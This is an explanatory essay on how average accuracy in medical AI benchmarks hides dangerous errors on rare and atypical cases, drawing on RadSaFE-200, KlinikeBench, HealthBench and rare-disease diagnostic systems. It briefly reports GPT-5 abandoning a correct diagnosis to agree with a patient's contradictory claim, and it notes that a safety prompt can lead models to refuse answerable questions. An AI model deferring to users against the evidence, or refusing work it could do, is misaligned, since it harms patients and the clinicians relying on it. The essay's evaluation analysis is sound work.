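Suppose that 2% of patients are dangerous tail cases, such as heart attacks without chest pain. A model diagnoses 40% of them correctly and 95% of everyone else, so its overall accuracy is

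0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 40% = 93.9%

The developer then releases a new version that gets 97% of the ordinary cases right but only 30% of the tail cases:

0.98 × 97% + 0.02 × 30% = 95.7%

The overall score rose by almost two points, but the model now misses more of the patients in the most danger. The table shows the same figures for 10,000 patients.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 9,800 ordinary patients | 490 | 294 |
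| Errors among 200 tail patients | 120 | 140 |
| All errors | 610 | 434 |
| Overall accuracy | 93.9% | 95.7% |

When 98% of cases are ordinary and 2% are in the tail, a one-point gain on ordinary cases offsets a 49-point loss in the tail. If the old version had got every tail case wrong, it would still have scored 93.1% overall. Similarly, a program that always gives an abbreviation's most common meaning can score well overall while getting every rarer meaning wrong.

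These figures are invented, but 40% accuracy on rare cases is not unrealistically low. Badhe and colleagues cite a study called MIMIC-RD, in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the patient's relevant signs.

### Adding the harm

To compare the two versions fairly, we also need to know how much harm each error does. If h is the average harm from an error in a slice, then

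expected harm per patient = w₁(1 − a₁)h₁ + w₂(1 − a₂)h₂ + … + wₙ(1 − aₙ)hₙ

Suppose an error on an ordinary case causes 1 unit of harm and an error on a tail case causes 50. Among 10,000 patients, the old version's 490 ordinary errors cause 490 units of harm and its 120 tail errors cause 6,000. Tail cases make up 2% of the patients and about 20% of the errors, but about 92% of the harm. The new version makes 176 fewer errors, but its 294 ordinary errors and 140 tail errors cause 7,294 units of harm, 12% more than the old version's 6,490.

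People will disagree about whether 50 is the right number, but choosing between the versions doesn't require an exact figure. The new version avoids 196 ordinary errors and adds 20 tail errors, so it does more harm overall if a tail error is more than 9.8 times as bad as an ordinary one. Most doctors would probably say that missing a heart attack is at least ten times as bad as a typical mistake about a minor illness.

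Giving each slice a single weight is still crude, because a rare or atypical case isn't necessarily more dangerous than an ordinary one, and some wrong answers to the same case are much worse than others. Rating the harm of each possible wrong answer would be better.

### Too few dangerous cases to measure

A team that wants to report tail accuracy separately may have too few cases to measure it. If tail cases make up 2% of patients, a random sample of 200 will contain four on average, and about one in 11 such samples will contain one or none.

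Suppose that a model gets all four right. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, we look for the rate p at which four correct answers in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, so p ≈ 53%

A perfect result on four tail cases can't rule out that the model gets half of all such cases wrong. A model with a 30% error rate on tail cases would get all four right about a quarter of the time.

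For n cases without an error, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. The table shows how slowly the bound falls.

| Tail cases, all correct | Random questions needed to find that many | 95% upper bound on the tail error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 53% |
| 25 | 1,250 | 11% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 3% |
| 300 | 15,000 | 1% |

Bounding the error rate at 1% takes about 300 tail cases if the model makes no errors, and about 470 if it makes one. These numbers assume that the cases are independent, unlike the 16 runs of each scenario in the ChatGPT Health study.

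The second row is close to the size of MedQA's test set, which has 1,273 questions. GPT-6.1 Sol got 40 of them wrong, for a score of 96.86%. If 2% of the questions were dangerous tail cases, about 25 in total, the model could have failed every one and still got that score. This is very unlikely, but the score alone doesn't rule it out.

A team needs far fewer cases if it selects tail cases deliberately instead of sampling at random. If it can identify 300 suitable cases in hospital records, it needs only those 300 rather than a random sample of 15,000.

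### Rating the harm of each wrong answer

A benchmark called RadSaFE-200 comes close to measuring harm directly. For *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) collected 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology, all in text without images. Before any model saw the questions, a radiologist examined all 865 answer options and marked three properties:

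- An option is high-risk if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement.
- It is unsafe, a stricter label, if the option itself supports an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation.
- It is a contradiction if it conflicts with a short explanation of the correct answer, which the radiologist also wrote.

One question describes a newborn girl whose X-ray shows an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal vessel running toward the diaphragm. The correct answer is scimitar syndrome, in which a vein from the lung drains to the wrong place. Two of the three wrong options are high-risk because they would lead to different surgical decisions. The third is an overlapping condition that wouldn't change the treatment. An ordinary benchmark would count all three as equally wrong.

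In March and April 2026, the team gave the questions to 34 open models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered every question under six conditions, for a total of 40,800 combinations. In five of the conditions, the prompt contained some text as evidence:

- the radiologist's explanation of the correct answer
- the same explanation with one distracting sentence added
- passages that a simple search had retrieved from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference
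- a report by a program that searched Radiopaedia in several steps and summarized what it found
- as much retrieved text as the model could accept

The table shows averages across the models. The last column shows how often a model chose a dangerous wrong option and did so consistently when asked repeatedly.

| Evidence in the prompt | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Unsafe answers | Contradictions | Consistent, dangerous errors |
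|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 1.8% | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Explanation and distraction | 92.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Simple search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 1.9% | 11.7% | 5.7% |
| Multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 1.6% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| As much text as possible | 74.0% | 10.6% | 2.0% | 11.6% | 6.0% |

The radiologist's explanation helped far more than anything else, but he wrote it knowing the correct answer. This result shows what the models could achieve with near-perfect evidence, which no hospital could supply for an undiagnosed patient. The two kinds of search are more realistic, but they reduced high-risk errors by only about two percentage points. Filling the prompt with as much text as possible made the models about 50% slower and barely changed their accuracy.

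In Wind and colleagues' study, a large gain in accuracy brought a large gain in safety, so their averages support a weaker claim than their conclusion that safety didn't track accuracy. Across the six conditions, the correlation between accuracy and the high-risk error rate is −0.99, mainly because the two conditions with the radiologist's explanation were much better on both measures than the other four. In every condition, between 40% and 47% of errors were high-risk, close to the roughly 43% expected if a model chose at random among all the wrong options in the test. The models' mistakes therefore showed little sign of being unusually dangerous or harmless.

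Small gains in accuracy were a less reliable sign of fewer dangerous errors. Models were 2.1 points more accurate with the multi-step search than with the simple one, but their rate of high-risk errors was also 0.7 points higher, and consistent, dangerous errors rose from 5.7% to 8.0%. The increase in high-risk errors is between one and two questions per model, so it could easily be due to the choice of questions.

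The rates also depend on who labels the options. A second radiologist, who didn't know the first one's labels, marked 69% of the options as high-risk, compared with the first's 33%. The two agreed on only 59.8% of the options. The second radiologist also marked 269 of the 289 options that the first had marked, so they mostly disagreed about the threshold for high risk. With the second radiologist's labels, the share of high-risk errors would probably be much higher.

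### Consistent but wrong

If models were less consistent when they were dangerously wrong, a hospital could flag unstable answers for a doctor to check. Wind and colleagues measured consistency by asking most of the models each question 20 times with some randomness. Their confidence score is 100% if a model always gives the same answer and falls as the answers spread over more options. The score measures consistency, not the probability of being right.

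Without evidence, the models were on average 94.9% confident in their correct answers and 87.8% confident in their high-risk errors. With the radiologist's explanation, they made far fewer high-risk errors, but their confidence in those that remained was still 85.4%. With the multi-step search, confidence in high-risk errors rose to 93.0%.

The team counted a dangerous error as overconfident if the score was at least 80%, which on a four-option question required at least 19 of the 20 answers to match. About two-thirds of the high-risk errors that models made without evidence were consistent enough to reach 80%, so a hospital that checked only answers below that score would miss them.

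Agreement between different models also provided limited protection. The team combined models into four groups of three and took a majority vote in each. Without evidence, all three models in a group chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions. Voting over repeated answers from one model changed its accuracy and high-risk error rate by less than one percentage point.

### A higher average and a worse slice

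RadSaFE-200 also contains a real example of the problem illustrated by the invented calculation. The multi-step search raised overall accuracy from 73.5% to 78.1%, but the effect differed by subject.

| Subject | Questions | Accuracy, no evidence | Accuracy, multi-step search | High-risk errors, no evidence | High-risk errors, multi-step search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 57 | 76.2% | 85.7% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
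| Bones, joints and muscles | 37 | 67.8% | 79.2% | 9.1% | 4.6% |
| Chest | 43 | 72.3% | 69.1% | 16.1% | 18.3% |
| Nuclear medicine | 11 | 51.1% | 43.8% | 31.3% | 38.8% |
| All questions | 200 | 73.5% | 78.1% | 12.0% | 10.3% |

Nuclear medicine, which uses radioactive tracers to make images, already had the lowest accuracy of any subject, and the search lowered it further. A hospital that looked only at the average in the bottom row might have introduced the search in every department.

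Accuracy can also be a poor guide to harm when we compare subjects. Without evidence, the models got 81.1% of heart questions right, with a high-risk error rate of 12.9%. They got 82.5% of questions about the kidneys and reproductive organs right, with a high-risk error rate of 3.6%. These results are based on 16 and 17 questions, and the nuclear medicine result on 11, so different questions could change them considerably. Testing more models wouldn't solve this, because all 34 answered the same few questions.

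### The fifteen worst questions

High-risk errors were concentrated in a small part of the test. Wind and colleagues ranked the questions by how many of the 34 models made a high-risk error when answering without evidence. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 52.9% and 97.1% of the models did so. These questions made up 7.5% of the test but accounted for 374 of roughly 816 high-risk errors, or about 46%.

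Some concentration of high-risk errors was inevitable because 62 of the 200 questions had no high-risk option. Many of the models are also closely related, such as six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and are likely to fail on the same questions. But if the errors had been spread evenly over the other 138 questions, the rate on each would have been about 17%, far below the rate on the worst 15.

All 15 questions ask for a diagnosis, compared with 59% of the full set. If the 15 had been chosen at random, the chance of this would be less than one in 1,000. Seven (47%) concern cancer, compared with 21% of all questions, and four (27%) concern children, compared with 13.5%. The labels may explain part of this pattern, because wrong options are more often labeled high-risk in the parts of the test that mostly ask for diagnoses.

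There is no evidence yet that these are the questions with rare terms or atypical patients. The team didn't choose questions for either property or record which ones had them, and it excluded cases that seemed too obscure from the 31 questions it wrote itself. Outsiders can't easily check, because the team had to leave much of the question text out of the public dataset for licensing reasons. Judging by their question numbers, all 15 belong to the parts with missing text. The answer options are public for 13 of them, though, so researchers could at least find out how rare the diseases are. To study the wording and the presentations, they would need to get the questions from the original sources and have them graded by doctors who don't know how the models did.

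The effect of evidence on the worst questions varied enormously, as these high-risk error rates show.

| Question | Subject | No evidence | Radiologist's explanation | Simple search | Multi-step search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | Nervous system, child | 97.1% | 64.7% | 91.2% | 41.2% |
| 44 | Chest and blood vessels, child | 85.3% | 0.0% | 88.2% | 97.1% |
| 50 | Nuclear medicine, cancer | 82.4% | 64.7% | 91.2% | 97.1% |
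| 60 | Chest and blood vessels, cancer | 82.4% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 100.0% |
| 70 | Nervous system, head and neck | 61.8% | 0.0% | 52.9% | 0.0% |

On question 60, the multi-step search program led all 34 models to a high-risk answer. The program wrote one report per question, and the team gave that report to every model, so one misleading report could affect them all. On question 70, the same program eliminated the high-risk errors.

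On questions 54 and 50, nearly two-thirds of the models chose a high-risk option even when given an explanation of the correct answer. The questions may be very difficult, but the answer key could also be wrong or the explanation poor. We can't tell which from the second radiologist's work, because he could see the correct answers. Several radiologists should answer these questions without the key before anyone uses them to judge new models.

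### Models that tie on accuracy

Two models with the same score can have very different weaknesses. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (June 2026), Shen, Wu and Yu tested seven models on invented cases written in clear, orderly prose, then on more realistic versions of the same cases. Depending on the set of cases, the realistic versions added irrelevant details, used everyday or emotional language, put events out of order, or included a patient's claim that contradicted the test results.

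In one set of 40 cases, the models judged how urgent each patient's condition was. Five of the seven models got 39 of the 40 clear versions right (97.5%). The table shows how these five did on two other measures.

| Model | Urgency, clear version | Correct judgments reversed by a contradiction | Extraction index, realistic versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 27.3% | 4.60 |
| DeepSeek | 97.5% | 5.9% | 4.79 |
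| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.5% | 10.3% | 5.06 |
| Qwen3-Max | 97.5% | 15.0% | 3.95 |
| Qwen3 32B, compressed | 97.5% | 5.3% | 1.47 |

The contradictions came from a separate set of 40 cases, in which GPT-5 reversed nine correct judgments. In one case, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but the patient insisted he didn't drink, and GPT-5 dropped the correct diagnosis. Shen and colleagues suggest that training a model to be agreeable makes it accept patients' claims too readily, but they didn't test this explanation.

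The extraction index measures how well a model picks out the important facts. It multiplies the share of those facts that the model finds by the share of its extracted facts that are relevant, then divides by a measure of the response's length, so a reply with the right facts and a lot of other material gets a low score. The published values must be on a different scale from the printed formula, which can't give more than 0.5 for a reply of 100 tokens.

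Shen and colleagues argue that the compressed model took in too little of the text to notice the contradictions, and that this is the only reason it seldom changed its judgments. But its judgments were mostly correct. Its reversal rate of 5.3% implies that it got 38 of the 40 clear cases right and kept 36 of those answers when the patient contradicted the tests. The model may be poor at listing facts but good at deciding which patients are in danger. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the facts it left out affected any decisions.

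The five tied models might differ noticeably on a longer test of the same kind, because a model that gets 39 of 40 cases right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 87% to nearly 100%. In addition, all the clinicians who wrote the cases came from one institution, and a language model judged the answers.

### A correct diagnosis after an incomplete examination

Accuracy can also hide what a model does before it reaches a diagnosis. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) had models examine simulated patients. Clinicians wrote 333 cases, and another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, played each patient. The models being tested could ask questions, order tests and take other actions, usually within 32 turns, before recording a diagnosis.

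To pass a case, a model had to record the correct diagnosis, complete every action the clinicians had marked as required, follow the rules for carrying out those actions, and ask about every topic on a list. A typical case had five required actions and four topics.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | All required actions completed | Share of required topics covered | All criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
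| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 49.8% | 84.4% | 28.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.4% | 24.0% | 85.1% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 53.2% | 73.5% | 23.4% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate of the 31 models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 were equally accurate, but GPT-6 Astra met all the criteria almost twice as often. In an extreme case, GPT-5.3-codex diagnosed 84.4% of the patients correctly but completed all the required actions for only 8.7% and passed 3.6%.

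Strict scoring is responsible for much of the low pass rate of 29.4%. If a model completed each of five required actions 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all five in only 44% of cases (0.85⁵), which is what Claude Opus 5 did. Missing about one action in seven is a weakness, but a much smaller one than 29.4% suggests. The models may also have skipped some actions because they had already found the diagnosis. The comparison included no doctors, so we don't know how often they would meet every criterion.

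The limit on steps doesn't seem to be the main problem. On a subset of 50 cases, Claude Opus 5 passed 34% with the usual limit and 38% with no limit.

Accuracy ignores skipped steps, while the pass rate counts them all equally, so failing to ask about a minor habit counts as much as failing to order the test that would have revealed a heart attack. A model can also pass with a poor consultation. In one case of a dangerous heart rhythm, a small Qwen model met all the criteria although it produced garbled sentences and recorded only a broad diagnosis. KlinikeBench would measure danger better if clinicians rated the harm of each omission, as the radiologist did for the answers in RadSaFE-200.

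### Slices without labels

A team can calculate accuracy on a subgroup of cases only if it knows which cases belong to that subgroup. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the term "hidden stratification" for what happens when a test's labels combine groups of patients on whom a model performs very differently. One of their medical imaging examples was a program that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat it. The program's overall score looked good even though it did much worse on patients without a drain, who were the ones who still needed a diagnosis.

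They described three ways to look for such groups, each with a weakness. Experts can add more detailed labels, but only for differences that occur to them. Experts can also look for patterns in a model's errors, but if a test has only four tail cases, the model may get them all right. Software can group similar cases automatically, but the groups may have no medical meaning.

For clinical text, useful labels would include how rare the terms are in public corpora, whether any of them are ambiguous, and how typical the presentation is. Notes that combine several of these difficulties are scarce. If 5% of notes contain a rare term that matters to the diagnosis, 5% describe an atypical patient, and the two are independent, only 0.25% of notes have both. A random sample would need about 120,000 notes to include 300 of them. KlinikeBench has a similar limitation. Because 278 of its 304 diagnoses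 appear in only one case, it can't show how well a model recognizes any particular disease.

### Scores that look at the worst results

Researchers have several alternatives to the average. Worst-slice accuracy is simply the lowest accuracy on any slice:

worst-slice accuracy = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

In the invented example, accuracy on the worst slice falls from 40% to 30% when the developer releases the new version, so this measure would have revealed the problem. But it doesn't cover slices that nobody has labeled, and it doesn't account for a slice's size or the harm its errors could cause. If a model's worst slice consists of questions about the history of medicine, the score could be very low without putting any patient at risk.

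Chance also lowers the measured worst-slice accuracy when there are many small slices. If a model has a true accuracy of 90% on each of 20 slices, and the test has ten cases per slice, there is a 77% chance that at least one slice will score 70% or lower. A team that tried to fix that slice could be responding to random variation. It should report the number of cases in each slice and test the worst ones again on new cases.

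A more extreme approach is to report a model's single worst result. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 690 scenarios designed to provoke unsafe behavior and scored each answer from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored 0 at least once. GPT-4o had a lower average, 0.948, but its worst score was 0.47. One zero in 690 scores lowers the average by only about 0.0014.

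The worst result is useful for finding failures to examine, but it is a poor basis for ranking models because it depends on a single answer and can only stay the same or get worse as a test gets longer. GPT-5 also gave the initial scores in this study. People checked the high-risk cases and some others, but all the researchers work for John Snow Labs, which sells medical AI.

HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, uses a different measure called worst-at-k. A model answers each question k times, and its final score is the average of its lowest scores across all questions. This measures whether the model is reliable when different people ask the same question or one person asks it again.

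However, worst-at-k can be misleading about which patients a model fails. For example, two hypothetical models could both be right 95% of the time. The first has a 5% chance of error on every question, while the second is always right on 95% of questions and always wrong on the other 5%.

| | One answer per question | Worst of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors spread over all questions | 95% | 44% |
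| Errors always on the same questions | 95% | 95% |

The second model scores much better on worst-at-16 because it gets the same 5% of questions wrong every time. But if those questions are the atypical heart attacks, it is the more dangerous of the two, and asking it again would never help those patients. Most of the high-risk errors in RadSaFE-200 were consistent in this way. Worst-at-k reveals unstable answers that a single run would miss, so it works best alongside slice accuracy.

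### The case against tests full of rare cases

A reasonable objection is that tests with many rare or atypical cases misrepresent everyday performance. If half the patients in a test have atypical heart attacks, a model that works well in an ordinary clinic could score very poorly, and a hospital might reject a tool that would have helped most of its patients.

The formula for overall accuracy solves much of this problem. Suppose that a test contains 300 ordinary cases and 300 tail cases, and a model gets 95% of the first group and 40% of the second right. The plain average is 67.5%, which describes no real clinic. But if tail cases make up 2% of a clinic's patients, the team can use that share to estimate the model's everyday accuracy:

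0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 40% = 93.9%

Polling companies do the same when they interview extra people from a small group and then give those answers less weight in the national result. Sampling this way reduces precision only slightly. With 300 cases of each kind, the estimate of everyday accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, compared with 1.9 for 600 random cases. The random sample would contain only about 12 tail cases, too few to measure accuracy on the tail well.

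A hospital can also weight the slice results by its own patient mix. If 5% of its patients were tail cases, the same model's overall accuracy at that hospital would be 92.3%. An emergency department and a family doctor could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model from the same slice results.

The objection is stronger when researchers choose cases because models fail on them. Hong and colleagues did something similar in their harder distraction test, which used only the most misleading sentences. Researchers can't weight accuracy on those questions to estimate accuracy on ordinary notes, because nobody knows how often such sentences occur. The formula works only if the 300 tail cases are a fair sample of the tail cases doctors see.

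Accuracy on rare and atypical cases also shouldn't be the only goal. A model could catch every atypical heart attack by suspecting a heart attack in every patient with nausea, but thousands of people would then have needless tests. Those false alarms are errors on ordinary cases, so they lower ordinary accuracy and add to the expected harm. An evaluation that contained only heart attacks wouldn't detect any of these false alarms, so it also needs to include patients with the same vague symptoms who turn out to have a stomach infection.

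## What reduces these failures

No single remedy prevents all of these failures. Looking up a term's seven-digit identifier doesn't help a model recognize a heart attack that causes no chest pain, and a longer list of possible diseases doesn't help it determine whether "MS" means multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. Each remedy also adds a step that can go wrong.

| Failure | Remedy | New error it can introduce |
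|---|---|---|
| Rare term | Look the term up in an ontology or dictionary | The search may miss the right entry |
| Ambiguous abbreviation | Write abbreviations out before diagnosis | A wrong expansion looks like part of the note |
| Rare disease | Train a model on simulated cases, or have it search for evidence | The model may suspect rare diseases too often or trust a misleading source |
| Atypical presentation | Change findings in the case and see whether the diagnosis changes | The test may cover only the first diagnoses the model thought of |
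| Too little information | Use a safety prompt that tells the model to abstain | The model may refuse questions it could answer |

### Looking a term up instead of recalling it

Language models recall few HPO identifiers, but software can look them up. *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes* (2026) describes a system that does this. If a note contains the phrase "near sighted", the system takes four steps:

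1. A language model marks the phrase as a sign that could matter.
2. Another program converts the phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of HPO terms.
3. The program retrieves the ten terms with the most similar embeddings.
4. A language model reads the ten terms with their definitions and chooses "Myopia", whose identifier is HP:0000545.

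"Near sighted" and "Myopia" have no words in common, so a search for matching words would fail here. The language model no longer has to remember seven digits, but it can choose the right term only if the search has found it:

P(correct) = P(right term is among the ten) × P(model chooses it, if it is there)

As an invented example, suppose that for ordinary phrases the search includes the right term among its ten results 95% of the time, and the language model then picks it 95% of the time. Overall accuracy is about 90%. If the search finds the right term for only 70% of unusual phrases, accuracy on those can't exceed 70%, however good the language model is. The concern is realistic because embedding programs, like language models, learn from text, so their searches may work worst for the rarest terms. A team could check this by reporting how often the ten results include the right term,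 separately for common and rare terms.

An ontology entry can also supply context that a short term lacks. In *MedCT*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) translated SNOMED CT, a very large ontology of clinical terms, into Chinese. Google Translate, given only the term, turned "Meyerson naevus" (a mole surrounded by eczema) into a sentence that means "Meyerson is very naive". A language model that was also given the entry's full name, synonyms and related terms correctly translated it as a mole. The model also identified "J3", which Google Translate left unchanged, as a level on the Jaeger scale for near vision. The team chose these examples and compared two different translation systems, so the examples illustrate the benefit of context but don't measure it.

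Different people can choose different entries for the same condition. When 14 doctors linked phrases in Chinese hospital notes to the new ontology, they found separate codes for "thyroid cancer" and "carcinoma of thyroid". If two hospitals chose different codes, a search for one code would miss patients recorded under the other. Codes also leave out detail, as RaDaR's hospital results showed.

Looking up identifiers works better than relying on a larger model to recall them, since even Llama 3.1 405B recalled very few. Abbreviations are less of a problem for strong models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already explain nearly all the terms in MedLingo. A dictionary would probably help these models most with one department's private shorthand, but someone in that department would have to write the dictionary.

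### Writing abbreviations out before diagnosis

In *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models*, Hier, Carrithers and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite 1,618 notes from a neurology clinic. They prompted it to write out abbreviations, correct spelling and grammar, replace informal terms with standard ones, and sort the text under headings. GPT-4 expanded an average of 15.8 abbreviations per note. They estimate that each note took about 20 seconds and cost 1 to 10 cents.

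The figure of 15.8 counts all expansions, right or wrong. The quality of the expansions was rated 4.74 out of 5 on average, but the ratings were a consensus between a human expert and GPT-4, which had produced the expansions. The team also compared 20 rewritten notes with the originals in detail and found no missing clinical content. With only 20 notes checked, as many as 14% of all rewritten notes could still be missing content.

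Even a low error rate would affect many notes. If GPT-4 got 1% of expansions wrong, and the errors were independent, about 15% of notes would contain at least one error. The task was probably easier than usual, because most of the clinic's patients had multiple sclerosis and the prompt gave that as the meaning of "MS". The same prompt could do harm in a cardiology clinic, where "MS" can mean mitral stenosis.

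Expanding an abbreviation wrongly can be worse than leaving it unexpanded, because every later step relies on the expansion. Suppose a clinician writes "hx of PE, now SOB", meaning that the patient has had a pulmonary embolism and is now short of breath. If the first model expands "PE" to "pulmonary edema", the lookup program returns the correct identifier for pulmonary edema, a search fetches articles about heart failure, and the diagnosing model suggests heart failure instead of a new clot, even though every step after the first worked properly. A model given the original note could at least have considered both meanings.

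Keeping every original abbreviation beside its expansion would reduce this danger. GPT-4 was prompted to do this only for common abbreviations, as in "magnetic resonance imaging (MRI)", so uncommon ones, which a model is more likely to get wrong, could be lost from the note. When the context doesn't favor one meaning, it would be safer to list the possible ones.

Replacing informal terms has a similar risk. GPT-4 changed "feeling blue" to "symptoms of depression", which turns a remark about mood into something closer to a diagnosis.

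The study measured the quality of the notes, not whether they led to better diagnoses. Strong models might gain little from the rewriting, since they can already interpret most shorthand. Older programs that search for exact words would probably gain more. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the original and rewritten versions of each note and comparing its accuracy, with separate results for notes that contain rare abbreviations, ambiguous abbreviations or neither.

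### Training on simulated rare diseases

Programs with stored disease profiles can outperform a language model's memory, as Exomiser did in the comparison by Reese and colleagues. Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025), in *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, used a program of this general kind to train a language model. Their method, RareScale, has four steps:

1. An expert system, whose rules medical experts wrote by hand, takes one of 575 rare diseases and generates a patient's symptoms from it.
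2. GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet turns the symptoms into a conversation in which a doctor questions the patient.
3. A small Llama 3.1 model trains on about 30,000 such conversations and learns to suggest up to five rare diseases.
4. For a new conversation, a larger model writes its own list of five diagnoses, considers the small model's suggestions, and chooses a final five from both lists.

The table shows how GPT-4o did on 3,403 new simulated conversations.

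| Source of the extra suggestions | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o itself | 26.0% | 52.7% |
| Small trained model | 33.1% | 74.4% |

GPT-4o did slightly worse when given its own rare-disease suggestions, so the improvement came from what the small model had learned. The improvement was also larger than the difference between the bigger models. On a stricter measure that counted only exact matches, the small model's suggestions raised GPT-4o's score from 22.8% to 55.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 20.3% to 47.3%.

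GPT-4o rejected many correct suggestions. The small model's list contained the right disease in 88.8% of the conversations and ranked it first in 64.2%. Every simulated patient had a rare disease, so rejecting a correct suggestion could only lower the score. In an ordinary clinic, where most patients have something common, it would be right to reject most suggestions of rare diseases. Schumacher and colleagues warn that rare diseases are hard to rule out without expensive tests and distress for the patient. Their evaluation can't show how often RareScale would lead to such tests, since it included no patients with common diseases.

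The simulated patients were also fairly typical. The team kept a case only if the expert system ranked the intended disease first, and dropped 55 diseases whose cases seldom met that test, such as Friedreich's ataxia. The results therefore provide little evidence about rare diseases that present atypically.

Wording greatly affected accuracy, even though the symptoms in all the conversations came from the same expert system. The small model trained only on conversations written by GPT-4o included the right disease in its list for 88.0% of new GPT-4o conversations, but only 44.2% of those written by Claude. Training on both kinds raised the figure for Claude's conversations to 77.8%. Real patients would describe their symptoms differently from either model, so accuracy could fall again.

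### Searching for evidence before answering

Another approach is to let the model search while it works on the case. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes Deep-DxSearch, a system built around MedGemma 27B. The system is agentic, meaning the model chooses each action based on what it has found so far. It can reason about the case, look up a disease's usual signs, find similar patients among more than 150,000 records, search the medical literature, or give a diagnosis. Training rewarded the system for correct diagnoses and for searches that found useful evidence.

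| System | Top-1, common diseases | Top-1, rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.8% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.0% | 34.0% |
| Deep-DxSearch | 42.2% | 52.5% |

Access to the same material raised GPT-4o's accuracy on common diseases only to 24.0%, so having the evidence was not enough. But Deep-DxSearch had also trained on other cases from the same datasets. On rare-disease cases from a Shanghai hospital, which the team had reserved for testing, it scored 46.3%, barely ahead of the 45.1% for MAC, a system in which several copies of a model discuss the case. Most of its lead may come from familiarity with the datasets.

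Three physicians reviewed 216 cases in which the system's top five diagnoses did not include the correct one. Half of the cases involved common diseases and half involved rare ones. The table shows how many cases, on average, the physicians attributed to each of four causes.

| Cause of failure | Common diseases (108 cases) | Rare diseases (108 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Debatable answer key | 40 | 15.3 |
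| Failure to identify key features | 20 | 15 |
| Premature closure | 24 | 31 |
| Failure to tell competing diseases apart | 12 | 18.7 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that unclear input and poor retrieval cause most failures in common diseases, while premature closure and faulty reasoning cause most failures in rare ones. The first row strongly supports part of this conclusion. In more than a third of the failures on common diseases, the system's answer may have been as reasonable as the one in the key. The other differences between common and rare diseases are smaller, and the one for premature closure could easily be due to chance. Premature closure was frequent in both groups, although the system could have kept searching.

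Searching also exposes a model to misleading evidence, like the search report that misled all 34 models on one RadSaFE-200 question.

### Newer search systems and harder patients

Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) tested a different system, liteOdyssey, in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*. They gave the model a diagnostic procedure written in ordinary language, without changing the model's parameters. The team developed the procedure by running it on 50 cases, having a second model criticize the results, and letting clinicians decide which corrections to adopt.

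In the procedure, the model starts with the patient's most specific signs, looks up genes and diseases linked to them, and argues for and against each candidate. If the model's confidence is low, it searches for recently described diseases. Before answering, it compares the leading diagnosis with rarer ones that fit the signs more closely.

| Cases | Correct disease first, model alone | Correct disease first, with liteOdyssey |
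|---|---|---|
| All 1,243 public test cases | 26.5% | 59.3% |
| Public cases with diseases not linked to a major rare-disease catalog | 10.7% | 60.7% |
| 515 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network | 16.7% | 20.4% |

The model was GPT-5.4 for the public cases and GPT-5.3 for the patients in the last row. The second row covers long-tail diseases, because Nguyen and colleagues used a missing catalog link as a sign that a disease was new or poorly indexed. The gain there was larger than the average, as we would expect if looking up evidence makes up for the model's limited exposure to such diseases.

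The patients in the last row came from the US program that Shyr and colleagues studied, and ordinary medical care had already failed to diagnose them. liteOdyssey ranked the correct disease first for about 19 more of the 515 patients than the model alone did. This gain was statistically significant (p = 0.027) but only about a ninth of the gain on public cases. Many of these patients had atypical illnesses affecting several organs. Public test cases also come largely from published reports, and liteOdyssey searches databases that draw on the same literature, which may make those cases easier to find.

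On the larger of the two public case sets, a small model with liteOdyssey scored much higher than a larger model without it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, scored 57.2% with liteOdyssey. GPT-5.4 scored 22.9% without it and 59.6% with it. Model size made more difference on the other set, where Qwen scored 40.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%, both with liteOdyssey. Qwen also got stuck in loops on some cases and had to start again.

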